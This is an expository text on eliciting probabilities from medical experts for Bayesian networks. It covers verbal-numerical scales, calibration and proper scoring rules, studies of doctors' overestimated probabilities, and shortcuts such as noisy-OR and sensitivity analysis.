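The oncologists had to estimate probabilities such as the chance that a patient can swallow only liquids, given a polyp-shaped tumor that encircles the esophagus and is more than 10 cm long. In the mathematical notation, a vertical bar separates the outcome from the conditions. The oncologists had trouble with what stood on either side of it and were still confused several interviews later. They had to answer by marking a line labeled 0, 50 and 100 once for each of the four levels of swallowing. They complained that the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to arrange their marks in a visually pleasing way.

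Asking about 100 patients did not help, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and the oncologists could not picture so many people with the same combination of features. They also found it hard to imagine the gambles and thought some were unethical. Renooij gives the example of winning a holiday if a patient dies. At five minutes each, 4,000 probabilities would also take more than 300 hours.

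After more than a year of trying these methods on and off, the researchers replaced the notation with ordinary sentences. One question described a polyp-shaped tumor shorter than 5 cm and asked how likely it was to have grown into the muscle layer of the esophagus, but no further. Beside each question was a vertical scale with numbers on one side and words on the other, from "(almost) impossible" to "(almost) certain". The researchers laid all the questions about the same kind of patient on the table together, so that the two oncologists could answer the easiest ones first and then divide the remaining probability among the others. The oncologists discussed each question and agreed on a single mark. The researchers assured them that rough answers would do for now, because they would later work out which probabilities mattered most and refine those.

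The oncologists now gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. Five interviews of about two hours each covered the part of the network that works out how far the cancer has advanced, which needed about 900 probabilities. The oncologists gave about 660 directly, and the researchers calculated the rest from "trends", which are rules relating one group of patients to another. Even all 900 over about ten hours would be only about 90 an hour, so the higher rate presumably leaves out some interview time. The method also moved much of the work to the researchers, who spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the answers.

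The oncologists found the new method much easier than anything they had used before. Van der Gaag and colleagues point out that the oncologists had also had plenty of practice by then, so the format may not be the only reason.

### How the researchers chose the words

*Talking probabilities* (Renooij and Witteman, 1999) reports the four studies, conducted in Dutch, that led to the scale. In the first, 53 people, mostly students, listed the words they commonly used for probabilities. They produced 144 expressions, but only seven came from more than a quarter of the participants. Renooij and Witteman added "undecided" to represent 50%.

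In the second study, 95 students put the eight words in order. Those who saw the words on their own mostly agreed. When the words appeared in sentences about medicine, nearly half the students seemed to judge whether the sentences were true instead of ranking the words.

In the third study, 84 students marked on a 10 cm line how different the words in each pair were in meaning. A program then found positions for the words that fitted these judgments as well as possible, and the researchers set "impossible" to 0% and "certain" to 100%.

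| Word | Position from the third study | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 100% |
| Possible | 86% | dropped |
| Probable | 86% | 85% |
| Expected | 79% | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | not included | 50% |
| Undecided | 38% | dropped |
| Uncertain | 25% | 25% |
| Improbable | 16% | 15% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% |

The researchers made more choices here than later summaries suggest. "Possible" was the most common word in the first study, but they dropped it because it had the same position as "probable". The students had not understood "undecided" as 50%, so the researchers replaced it with "fifty-fifty", which had not been part of any of the first three studies. Van der Gaag and colleagues later wrongly listed "fifty-fifty" among the words people had volunteered.

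The fourth study tested whether a word and its matching number led to the same decisions. For instance, 123 people decided whether to prescribe a drug to a patient who might be allergic to it. Some saw the risk as a word, such as "probable", and others as the matching number, such as 85%. Their decisions were generally similar. The main exception was "uncertain", which in some situations led to different decisions from 25%. The difference appeared only when the words were in random order, so it may matter less on a scale, where people can see that "uncertain" comes below "fifty-fifty".

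### How the format changes the answers

The oncologists sometimes understood the words differently from how the scale defined them. Because they avoid telling patients that something is impossible, they used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, though the scale placed it near 15%. With the numbers beside the words, they could see the mismatch and mark a lower point. They relied on the words most when they were unsure, and used the numbers more as the interviews went on.

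The printed numbers seem to have influenced the oncologists as well. Of the probabilities they gave directly, 63% fell exactly on one of the seven printed values, but most of these answers were 0% or 100%, which are often correct. For example, 144 of the network's probabilities had to be 0% or 100%, because the stage of a cancer is defined by how deep it has grown and how far it has spread. Without the 0% and 100% answers, the share drops to 20%. In *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale* (2002), Witteman and Renooij cite the 20% as evidence that the oncologists used the whole scale, but don't mention that it excludes the 0% and 100% answers.

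A better sign of the scale's influence is that 15% and 85% were among the ten most common direct answers. People choosing freely would probably say 10% or 20% more often than 15%. The oncologists also said they would have liked a printed 40%, yet they gave that answer only seven times. Only a comparison with a differently labeled scale could show whether they rarely needed 40% or rarely chose numbers that weren't printed.

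Witteman and Renooij compared their scale, which had both words and numbers, with one that had the same numbers but no words. They gave 107 students eight questions with known answers, such as the chance that two people in a class of 20 share a birthday (41%). The words made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made the students more confident. On a five-point scale, arts students rated their certainty at 3.5 with the words and 2.9 without, and mathematics students at 3.7 and 3.3. Their confidence was unrelated to whether their answers were right. An expert who faces hundreds of questions may well need a scale that feels comfortable, but an interviewer shouldn't assume that comfort means the answers are good.

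In a smaller test, 21 students answered the same questions on the word-and-number scale twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.75 overall, but it ranged from 0.36 to 0.99 for individual students. Witteman and Renooij also mention an informal trial in which chess players estimated their chances of winning from given positions. Whether the scale had words, numbers, both or neither made no difference to their estimates, confidence or speed. All these tests were small, and few participants were experts answering questions from their own field. When Renooij reviewed the methods in 2001, she knew of no systematic study that compared them for building Bayesian networks.

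Asking people for a second range can change their answers more than changing the probability requested for a single range. In a 1976 paper that Howard and Matheson also reprinted, E. C. Capen, who worked in the oil industry, describes quizzing more than 1,200 members of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. They answered factual questions, such as the length of the Amazon, with a range that should have a stated chance of containing the truth. That chance varied between groups from 30% to 98%, but this made little difference to the results, and on average about 68% of the true answers fell outside the ranges. Capen then asked 98 members in Houston for a 90% range and a 50% range at the same time. Their 90% ranges missed only about 41% of the answers, while their 50% ranges missed 73%. Giving two ranges made people distinguish between 90% and 50%, though both sets of ranges were still too narrow.

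## Measuring whether experts' probabilities match what happens

Capen knew the answers to his quiz, so he could see at once that the engineers' ranges were too narrow. It takes longer to check a doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of pneumonia. If the patient turns out not to have it, the estimate may still have been right, because three in ten such patients should not have it. Judging someone's probabilities requires many of them, along with the outcomes.

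### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an expert is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 forecasts that the US broadcaster published for 42 places over 14 months. Rain or snow fell in about 21% of the forecast periods. A forecaster who said 21% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. One who said 60% before every wet period and 40% before every dry one would have discriminated perfectly but been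 poorly calibrated.

The AUC from the lung cancer and urinary infection studies measures only discrimination, so it would stay the same if someone halved all of a network's probabilities. Calibration matters more when the numbers go into a probability table, because the program multiplies them together and their actual size affects the result.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty, and the average penalty depends on both calibration and discrimination. Weather forecasters mostly use the Brier score. For a question with several possible answers, it is

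B = ½ Σ (eᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of answer i, and eᵢ is 1 for the answer that turned out to be true and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability p, the penalty comes to (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability the person gave to whatever happened. It punishes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if the person had called the outcome impossible.

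Both scores are proper, which means that people can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but states p. The Brier penalty they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the stated probability p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so the penalty falls until p reaches q and rises after that.

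Adding up the plain differences |eᵢ − pᵢ| looks just as reasonable, and Zagoria and Reggia used this score in a 1983 study of medical decision support. But it is not proper, as Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) point out in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*. The expected penalty is 2q + 2(1 − 2q)p, which is a straight line. When q is more than ½, the line slopes down all the way to p = 1, so people do best by claiming to be certain. Here are the penalties that someone who believes 70% should expect:

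| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.60 |

### The Great Ormond Street study

In a paper first presented in 1989, Spiegelhalter and colleagues used the Brier score to test three cardiologists at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. Other hospitals referred about 200 newborns with suspected heart disease there each year. The right treatment had to begin before the babies travelled, so the hospital wanted a program to help its doctors diagnose them over the telephone.

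The cardiologists considered 27 diseases and 24 questions that a doctor would ask on the phone. For each disease, they agreed on how often newborns would show each possible finding. This took 999 separate judgments. The researchers asked them to avoid unjustified precision and give ranges, such as 30–40%. The hospital then recorded the telephone answers for 200 new babies and confirmed each diagnosis after the baby arrived. Some of the results were:

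| Disease | Finding | Cardiologists' range | Babies with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart | Heart failure as main problem | 90–95% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hypoplastic left heart | Grunting | 30–40% | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Aortic stenosis | Heart failure as main problem | 90–95% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Aortic stenosis | Cyanosis as main problem | 0% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Non-urgent heart disease | Murmur without symptoms as main problem | 100% | 11 of 21 (52%) |

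The judgments about hypoplastic left heart, in which the left side of the heart is underdeveloped, were remarkably good, but the cardiologists were much too sure about non-urgent heart disease.

Over 3,944 answers, the mean Brier score was 0.12. This is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect expert gets high penalties on a disease with varied signs. If half the babies with a disease have some finding, nobody can average better than 0.25 on it. The researchers therefore took the midpoint of each range, calculated the penalty that a perfectly calibrated expert would expect, ½(1 − Σpᵢ²), and subtracted it from the actual penalty. A positive average difference means the probabilities were too extreme, and a negative one means they were too cautious.

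For example, one baby with aortic stenosis, a narrowing that obstructs blood leaving the heart, had a murmur as the main problem. The cardiologists had given this a probability of 4.6%, so the penalty was 0.91, compared with an expected 0.04. Overall, their probabilities were somewhat too extreme.

The probabilities looked close to the observed frequencies when the researchers grouped them all by size. Of 297 events that the cardiologists put at 41–50%, 131 (44%) happened. But 74 of the 3,210 events that they gave no chance also happened.

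Grouping can make experts' probabilities look more accurate than they are, because estimates that are too high for one disease can cancel out estimates that are too low for another. But the test was also harsher than it should have been, because the cardiologists had based their probabilities on what they would find at their own hospital, while the data came by phone from other doctors, who might miss or misdescribe a sign. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought this could explain why the probabilities seemed too extreme, and they planned to repeat the comparison with findings from the specialist hospital.

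### Zeros and imaginary patients

Being wrong about even 2% of the zeros matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a disease by the probability of each finding given that disease, so a single zero makes the result zero. The cardiologists had ruled out cyanosis, a bluish color caused by lack of oxygen, as the main problem in aortic stenosis, but it was the main problem in one of the four babies with that disease. A program using the cardiologists' numbers would have rejected the correct diagnosis for that baby, whatever the other findings. The researchers provisionally treated every zero as a range of 0–4%, whose midpoint is close to the actual error rate.

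An expert who is certain that a rate is zero also makes the estimate impossible to revise, because every other rate then has a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise however many cases come in. A range allows revision, and the researchers used its width to decide how quickly real cases should change the estimate.

They did this by converting each range into a sample of imaginary patients. For grunting in hypoplastic left heart, the cardiologists' range was 30–40%. The researchers assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that there was about a two-to-one chance that the true rate lay inside it. That is roughly the chance that a sample's result lies within one standard error of the truth. So they calculated how many babies it would take to get a standard error of 5 percentage points around 35%:

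0.05 = √(0.35 × 0.65 / n), so n = 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² = 91

The cardiologists' opinion therefore counts as 91 imaginary babies, 32 of whom grunted. If the next real baby with the disease grunts, the fraction becomes 33 out of 92, or 35.9%. After all 19 real babies, 7 of whom grunted, the fraction was 39 out of 110, or 35.5%. The estimate hardly changed because the cardiologists had been fairly confident and right. If they had given a range of 15–55%, their opinion would have counted as fewer than six babies, and one grunting baby would have raised the probability from 35% to about 45%.

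When a question has more than two answers, the researchers use the least precise range to choose one imaginary sample size for all of them. Real cases can then correct some of the estimates of zero. In aortic stenosis, the cardiologists' opinion about the main problem counted as 69 babies, none with cyanosis. Adding the four real babies raised the rate to 1 in 73. But if experts give every possible answer either 0% or 100%, the imaginary sample is infinitely large and real cases make no difference. The cardiologists had done this for the main problem in non-urgent heart disease, one of the judgments that most needed correcting. The researchers were trying out large but finite samples for such cases.

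### Doctors and weather forecasters

Three specialists at a leading hospital may not be typical of doctors. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the US, most of them physicians and about half still in training. They read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct answers from published research, shown here in brackets after the median estimates:

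| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

The practitioners' twelve median estimates were all too high. Such errors could affect treatment, since 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative chest X-ray.

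Another question was about a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case, but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, we should expect one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer was 95%.

Morgan and colleagues also used the estimates before and after each test to calculate the likelihood ratio that each practitioner had implicitly applied. The median for a positive urine culture was 9, the same as in the published evidence. For a positive exercise stress test, it was 21, but it should have been between 2 and 2.7. A negative mammogram typically left the estimate unchanged, though it should have reduced the odds of cancer to less than a quarter of their previous value. The researchers attribute most of the overestimation to the starting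 probabilities, which were too high in every scenario.

The survey is not a strict test of calibration, because the patients were invented and the correct answers came from averages in other studies. Answers to the urinary case may also have depended on how practitioners defined infection. The case described bacteria without symptoms, which some may have counted as an infection.

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that doctors also overestimated the probability of pneumonia in real patients they were treating at an outpatient clinic. The doctors were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should count, and they seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was. They appear to have understood the evidence fairly well but gave probabilities that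 were too high overall.

Weather forecasters have a better record. Bickel and Kim found that when The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of rain between 40% and 90%, it rained about as often as forecast. But when the forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect that the editing software causes this error. Forecasters edit a description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the probability itself, and a program adjusts the numbers to fit. The program treats any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, so it may barely distinguish between low probabilities.

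Computer models produced the forecasts for seven to nine days ahead, and people rarely edited them. About a quarter of the eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance of rain, and very few gave 50%. The channel would have had a better average Brier score at eight days if it had forecast the average frequency of rain every day. Rain is harder to predict that far ahead, but this doesn't excuse poor calibration, because a forecaster who knows little can still be well calibrated by staying close to the average.

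### Probabilities that contradict each other

Researchers can find some errors without waiting for outcomes, because a person's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* cites a survey in which physicians read about a woman with chest pain and gave probabilities for several diagnoses. Many physicians gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and their estimates for a heart attack ranged from 1% to 99%.

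People tend to underestimate possibilities that nobody has listed. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave the last option 50%. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The longer list also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

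Doctors in Tel Aviv made a similar mistake about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each of the 52 doctors judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dying in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaving the hospital but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living between one and ten years | 55% |
| Living more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The researchers also tested whether people overestimate whatever an interviewer asks about. They asked half of 149 medical students for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and the other half for the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the students did not seem to overestimate whichever outcome they were asked about. The problem therefore seems to come from leaving several alternatives unnamed, and yes-or-no questions should be safer.

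A network builder who gives a variable three named values and one called "other" will probably get too low a number for "other". Naming the alternatives in equal detail and asking about them side by side is better, as the Dutch researchers did when they laid related questions on the table together. Rescaling the answers to add up to 100% doesn't help, because the Stanford doctors' answers already added up to 100%.

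Doctors also have trouble combining the probabilities of steps in a sequence. A biopsy can reveal lung cancer only if the patient has cancer and the biopsy detects it. If the patient has a 60% chance of having cancer, and the biopsy has an 80% chance of detecting it when it is there, the chance of both is 48%. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 lung specialists and obstetricians about two-step sequences in their own fields. They found that 78.1% gave the whole sequence a probability at least as high as one of its steps, which is impossible unless the other step is certain. Only one doctor gave exactly the product of the two probabilities.

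This matters less for a Bayesian network, because the builders ask experts about each step and the program multiplies the answers. Those answers can still be wrong. For one step, obstetricians' estimates for the same patient ranged from 2% to 93%.

### Why doctors' probabilities are often too high

The Great Ormond Street cardiologists estimated how often a disease produces a finding, whereas Morgan's practitioners estimated the chance of a disease from the findings. Pathfinder's expert had found the first kind of question easier. Confusing the two kinds of probability could also explain why the median answer about the hypothetical disease was 95%, which is the chance that a healthy person tests negative.

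The direction of the question can't be the whole explanation. The doctors in Tel Aviv went from a known disease to its outcome, the supposedly easier direction, and their answers still added up to 164%. Weather forecasters reason from evidence to an uncertain event, yet they are often well calibrated. The two medical studies also differ in other ways. The cardiologists were specialists who agreed on their answers, while most of Morgan's practitioners finished the survey in less than half an hour. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that their experts may have done better than the clinicians in an earlier study of abdominal pain because researchers had carefully studied the signs of congenital heart disease.

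Feedback probably helps the forecasters, who find out within a day whether it rained. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cough may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia. But doctors can evidently learn how common some conditions are. *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues, 1982) looked at three diagnoses related to coughs. Physician assistants and experienced clinicians were right about how common each one was compared with the others.

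Remembering cases is a poor substitute for counting them, though. In *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia*, Poses and Anthony (1991) studied 227 hospital patients whose doctors had ordered tests for bacteria in the blood. The doctors' estimates of the probability of infection were related to what they remembered of recent patients who had it. They may have mistaken a chance cluster of cases for a trend.

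Doctors may also raise a probability because they fear missing a disease. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Morgan's practitioners partly reported how ready they were to act. In their model, the stated odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the harm of failing to treat a sick patient to the harm of treating a healthy one. Suppose a doctor believes the chance of pneumonia is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and considers a missed case 16 times as bad as needless treatment. The doctor would then state odds of 16 to 4, which is 80%.

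If leaving pneumonia untreated is 16 times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/(16 + 1), or about 6%. A doctor can therefore say 20% and still prescribe antibiotics, without inflating the probability to justify treatment. In the 1982 study by Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues, most doctors seemed to have a cutoff above which they acted as if the patient had pneumonia. The cutoffs differed widely between doctors, who may have weighed the two errors differently.

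Nixon and colleagues calculated that the survey answers imply a cost ratio of 15.8 for pneumonia. They estimated 14.7 from an earlier study of doctors' attitudes and call the match a strong argument for their explanation. The match is weaker evidence than they suggest, because with the survey's median answers for pneumonia their formula gives anything from about 4 to 22, depending on whether we use the estimates from before or after the X-ray and which end of the evidence range we choose. They also had to assume that the doctors' private beliefs were accurate. And fear of a missed diagnosis can hardly explain the 95% answer about an unnamed disease.

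The earlier study was *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities* (Heckerling, Tape and Wigton, 1992), and its own results seem to contradict the explanation. The researchers asked 52 doctors how bad it would be to miss a pneumonia or order an unnecessary X-ray, and compared the answers with the probabilities they gave for 886 emergency patients. Doctors who were relatively more worried about missing a pneumonia gave lower probabilities on average, with a correlation of −0.30. However, the study included only patients for whom the doctors had ordered an X-ray. Worried doctors will order X-rays for patients who probably don't have pneumonia, which lowers their average even if they report every probability honestly.

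Poses and Anthony found a similar pattern with blood infections. The doctors' estimates were too high overall, but lower for patients who were more likely to die if infected. The researchers call this wishful thinking, and it persisted when they accounted for how ill the patients were. But their study also included only patients whose doctors had ordered a test, and doctors may test fragile patients on weaker suspicion.

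Levy and Hershey (2008), in *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They asked volunteers on the web to imagine having a serious illness and being offered a treatment with a "small probability" of success. They randomly assigned the volunteers to estimate this probability either before or after learning the diagnosis. The order made no difference when the diagnosis made treatment the obvious choice, but when the decision was close, the estimates of people who already knew the diagnosis depended more on whether they wanted the treatment. This is good evidence that values can affect stated beliefs, but the volunteers were not doctors making decisions about patients.

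Doctors' concern about consequences can evidently push their probabilities up or down, so an analyst can't remove the effect with a standard correction. Nixon and colleagues recommend asking about consequences separately whenever researchers ask doctors for probabilities. Analysts can also detect errors by comparing probabilities with outcomes, even when they don't know the cause. If only a third of the patients given an 80% chance of pneumonia have it, then 80% is too high, whether the doctors feared missing a case or miscalculated.

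### What experience and feedback change

Years of practice alone do little to make doctors' probabilities more accurate. In Morgan's survey, the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia before the X-ray was 80% among doctors in training and 85% among fully trained ones. For breast cancer before a mammogram, the fully trained doctors did somewhat better, with a median estimate of 2% compared with 5%, but the probability based on the evidence was below 0.3%. Arkes and colleagues found no significant relation between how long ago doctors had earned their degrees and how much they overestimated the probabilities of the two-step sequences.

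Changing the order of the questions didn't help with those sequences either. Arkes and colleagues asked one group of obstetricians about the two steps first, so that they could multiply their own answers. About 70% still gave an impossible probability for the whole sequence, compared with 75% of those asked about the whole sequence first, and the difference was not significant. The doctors apparently didn't know the multiplication rule or didn't see that it applied, and the survey didn't teach it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors spell out the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind, which might reduce overconfidence, but they didn't test this as training.

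With enough outcomes, it may be easier to correct experts' probabilities than to teach the experts to give better ones. Someone who knows The Weather Channel's record can read a same-day forecast of 20% as about 5%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues wanted the program to score each probability as a new case came in, and then update it. The scores would show early which judgments were poor, so that the researchers could question the experts about them again.

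The number of cases limits how precisely calibration can be measured. Bickel and Kim had 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20%. If those forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 99% chance of the observed frequency falling within 1.5 percentage points of 20%. For 50 patients given a 20% probability, the margin would be about 15 points. The Netherlands Cancer Institute sees few esophageal cancer patients a year, and many of the network's probabilities concern rare combinations of findings, so most of them would go unchecked for decades.

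## Reducing the number of questions and finding which answers matter

Even an expert who gives good probabilities may have far too many to give. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, write the size of a variable's probability table as

numbers needed = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1)

where s₁ to sₙ are how many values each of the n variables pointing to it can take, and s is how many it can take itself. A yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ numbers, or 1,024, and an eleventh cause would double that. Many of the questions would be about combinations that no expert has ever seen.

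Data can rarely fill such a table either. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 networks for environmental risk, in which the numbers came from experts alone in 18 and from both experts and data in another 41. Builders therefore use shortcuts that generate a whole table from a few answers. Each shortcut relies on an assumption about how the causes work, which the expert can help check.

### Noisy-OR

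Suppose that an infection alone gives 80% of patients a fever, and a reaction to a drug alone gives 50% a fever. If the two act independently, a patient with both avoids a fever only when neither causes one, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The chance of a fever is therefore 0.9. This rule is called noisy-OR, and in general it is

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability that one of the causes present would produce the effect by itself. Builders usually add a "leak", the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present, because no diagram includes everything. Ten causes then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

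An expert who says that a cause produces the effect 60% of the time has probably counted the leak in that figure. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, first published in 1989, gives a version that avoids counting it twice:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) × … × (1 − pₙ)/(1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the leak. Henrion had built a network of about 30 variables with a plant pathologist to diagnose root damage in apple trees. Trees that grow late in the season are more easily hurt by cold. The pathologist put the chance of late growth at 10% normally, 60% after a warm fall and 80% after late pruning. For a tree with both, the formula gives 91%, and the pathologist had said 90%. For another symptom, the loss of fine root hairs, noisy-OR replaced 18 numbers with 5. Most of the results were close to the pathologist's own answers, but the largest gap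 was 15 percentage points.

Noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone and that no cause changes how another works. *Knowledge Acquisition from Human Experts for Building Bayesian Network Models* (Oniśko, 2007) describes checking these assumptions with a liver specialist for HEPAR II, a network that diagnoses liver disorders. One question was about two patients taking drugs that can harm the liver, only one of whom abuses alcohol. If the drugs are much more likely to affect that patient, noisy-OR doesn't fit. The specialist found 25 variables that seemed to fit noisy-OR and gave the 189 numbers needed for them in about four hours.

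Noisy-OR did not fit bleeding well. The specialist gave a 1% chance of bleeding to patients with an extremely low platelet count but a normal INR (a test of clotting), and the same chance to patients with a very abnormal INR but normal platelets. Noisy-OR would give patients with both problems a 2% chance, but the specialist gave them 90%. Asking directly about one or two combinations is a quick way to catch a mistake like this.

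Doctors can also misjudge the leak, because they tend to think of the patients in their hospital rather than the general population. The specialist first gave men under 30 an 80% chance of having functional hyperbilirubinemia, a buildup of bile pigment in the blood, and changed it to 10% when Oniśko explained that the question was about the general population. It helped to phrase the question in terms of 100 people on a tram.

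### Ranked nodes, partitions and trends

Another shortcut, ranked nodes, suits variables whose values run from low to high. Suppose the quality of care in a hospital depends on the skill of its staff and on its equipment, and all three variables have five levels. The expert would have to give 100 numbers to fill in the full probability table. With ranked nodes, the levels are equal sections of a scale from 0 to 1, so "very low" is centered on 0.1 and "very high" on 0.9. The expert only has to say how strongly each cause affects the result and how uncertain the result is.

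If skill counts three times as much as equipment, a hospital with very high skill and very low equipment scores (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7, the middle of "high". A program then spreads the probability around this point. Using a weighted average assumes that strength in one cause can always make up for weakness in another. An expert who looks at the row for a hospital with hardly any equipment may object that nobody could provide good care there. The builder can then switch to a rule that gives more weight to the weakest cause.

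Pathfinder used partitions. For each feature of a lymph node, Nathwani sorted the diseases into groups in which he thought the feature was equally common, and gave one set of probabilities for each group. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that the tables held 74,854 probabilities, but he had to give only 13,736. The figure of 14,000 from 1992 presumably also leaves out the probabilities copied within groups. If he grouped diseases wrongly, a single answer would be wrong for several of them, and pathologists would find the feature more often in some than in others.

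Druzdzel suggests in *Probability Elicitation for Bayesian Networks*, a set of lecture slides, that experts may also give better answers when they have fewer questions to answer. Pathfinder offers some support. In 12 test cases, Nathwani rated the later version of the program clearly above the earlier one, and he and Heckerman credited partitions for the improvement in four of the cases.

The Dutch oncologists came up with trends themselves. After estimating how deeply one type of esophageal tumor grows, they said that patients with another type were "10% worse off". Van der Gaag and colleagues took this to mean that 10% of the patients in each category would move one category deeper:

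| Depth of tumor | First type | Change | Second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (shallowest) | 0.20 | − 0.02 | 0.18 |
| T2 | 0.40 | + 0.02 − 0.04 | 0.38 |
| T3 | 0.30 | + 0.04 − 0.03 | 0.31 |
| T4 (deepest) | 0.10 | + 0.03 | 0.13 |

(The starting probabilities here are invented.) A trend assumes that the same share of patients moves up from every category. The researchers could check this assumption against hospital records for 23 of the 65 trends. Nine fitted the records and 14 did not. For four of those 14, a weaker trend or one in the opposite direction fitted better. Many comparisons involved very few patients, so a good fit proves little, and the results give no reason to trust the trends without checking them.

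### Finding the numbers that matter

Van der Gaag and colleagues planned to refine the oncologists' rough answers by first running a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the numbers in the network to see how much its conclusions change. They would then go back to the experts about the most influential numbers, perhaps with a slower method such as gambles, and repeat the analysis. They would stop when the network worked well enough, when better answers were no longer worth the effort, or when the experts had nothing more to add.

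A medical test shows how much the numbers can differ in influence. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. The test detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and is also positive for a share x of healthy people. By Bayes' rule,

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99x) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99x)

If we instead fix the false positives at 5% and let the sensitivity s vary, we get

P(disease | positive) = 0.01s / (0.01s + 0.0495)

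| Sensitivity | False positives | Probability of disease after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 5% | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |

Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and the test finds nine of them. Improving the test's sensitivity can add at most one true positive, whereas cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1% removes about 40 of the 50 false positives. An interviewer with an hour should therefore use it to ask about the false positive rate.

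Both formulas divide one straight-line function by another, as does the formula for how a result depends on any single number in a Bayesian network. A program can therefore draw the whole curve from the results at just a few values. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, discuss two ways of summarizing such a curve. One is its slope at the expert's answer. In our example, the slope is 2.6 for false positives (ignoring the minus sign) and 0.14 for sensitivity, so an error of one percentage point in either moves the result by about that many points. The slope describes only small errors because it changes along the curve, and for false positives it reaches 25 at a rate of 1%.

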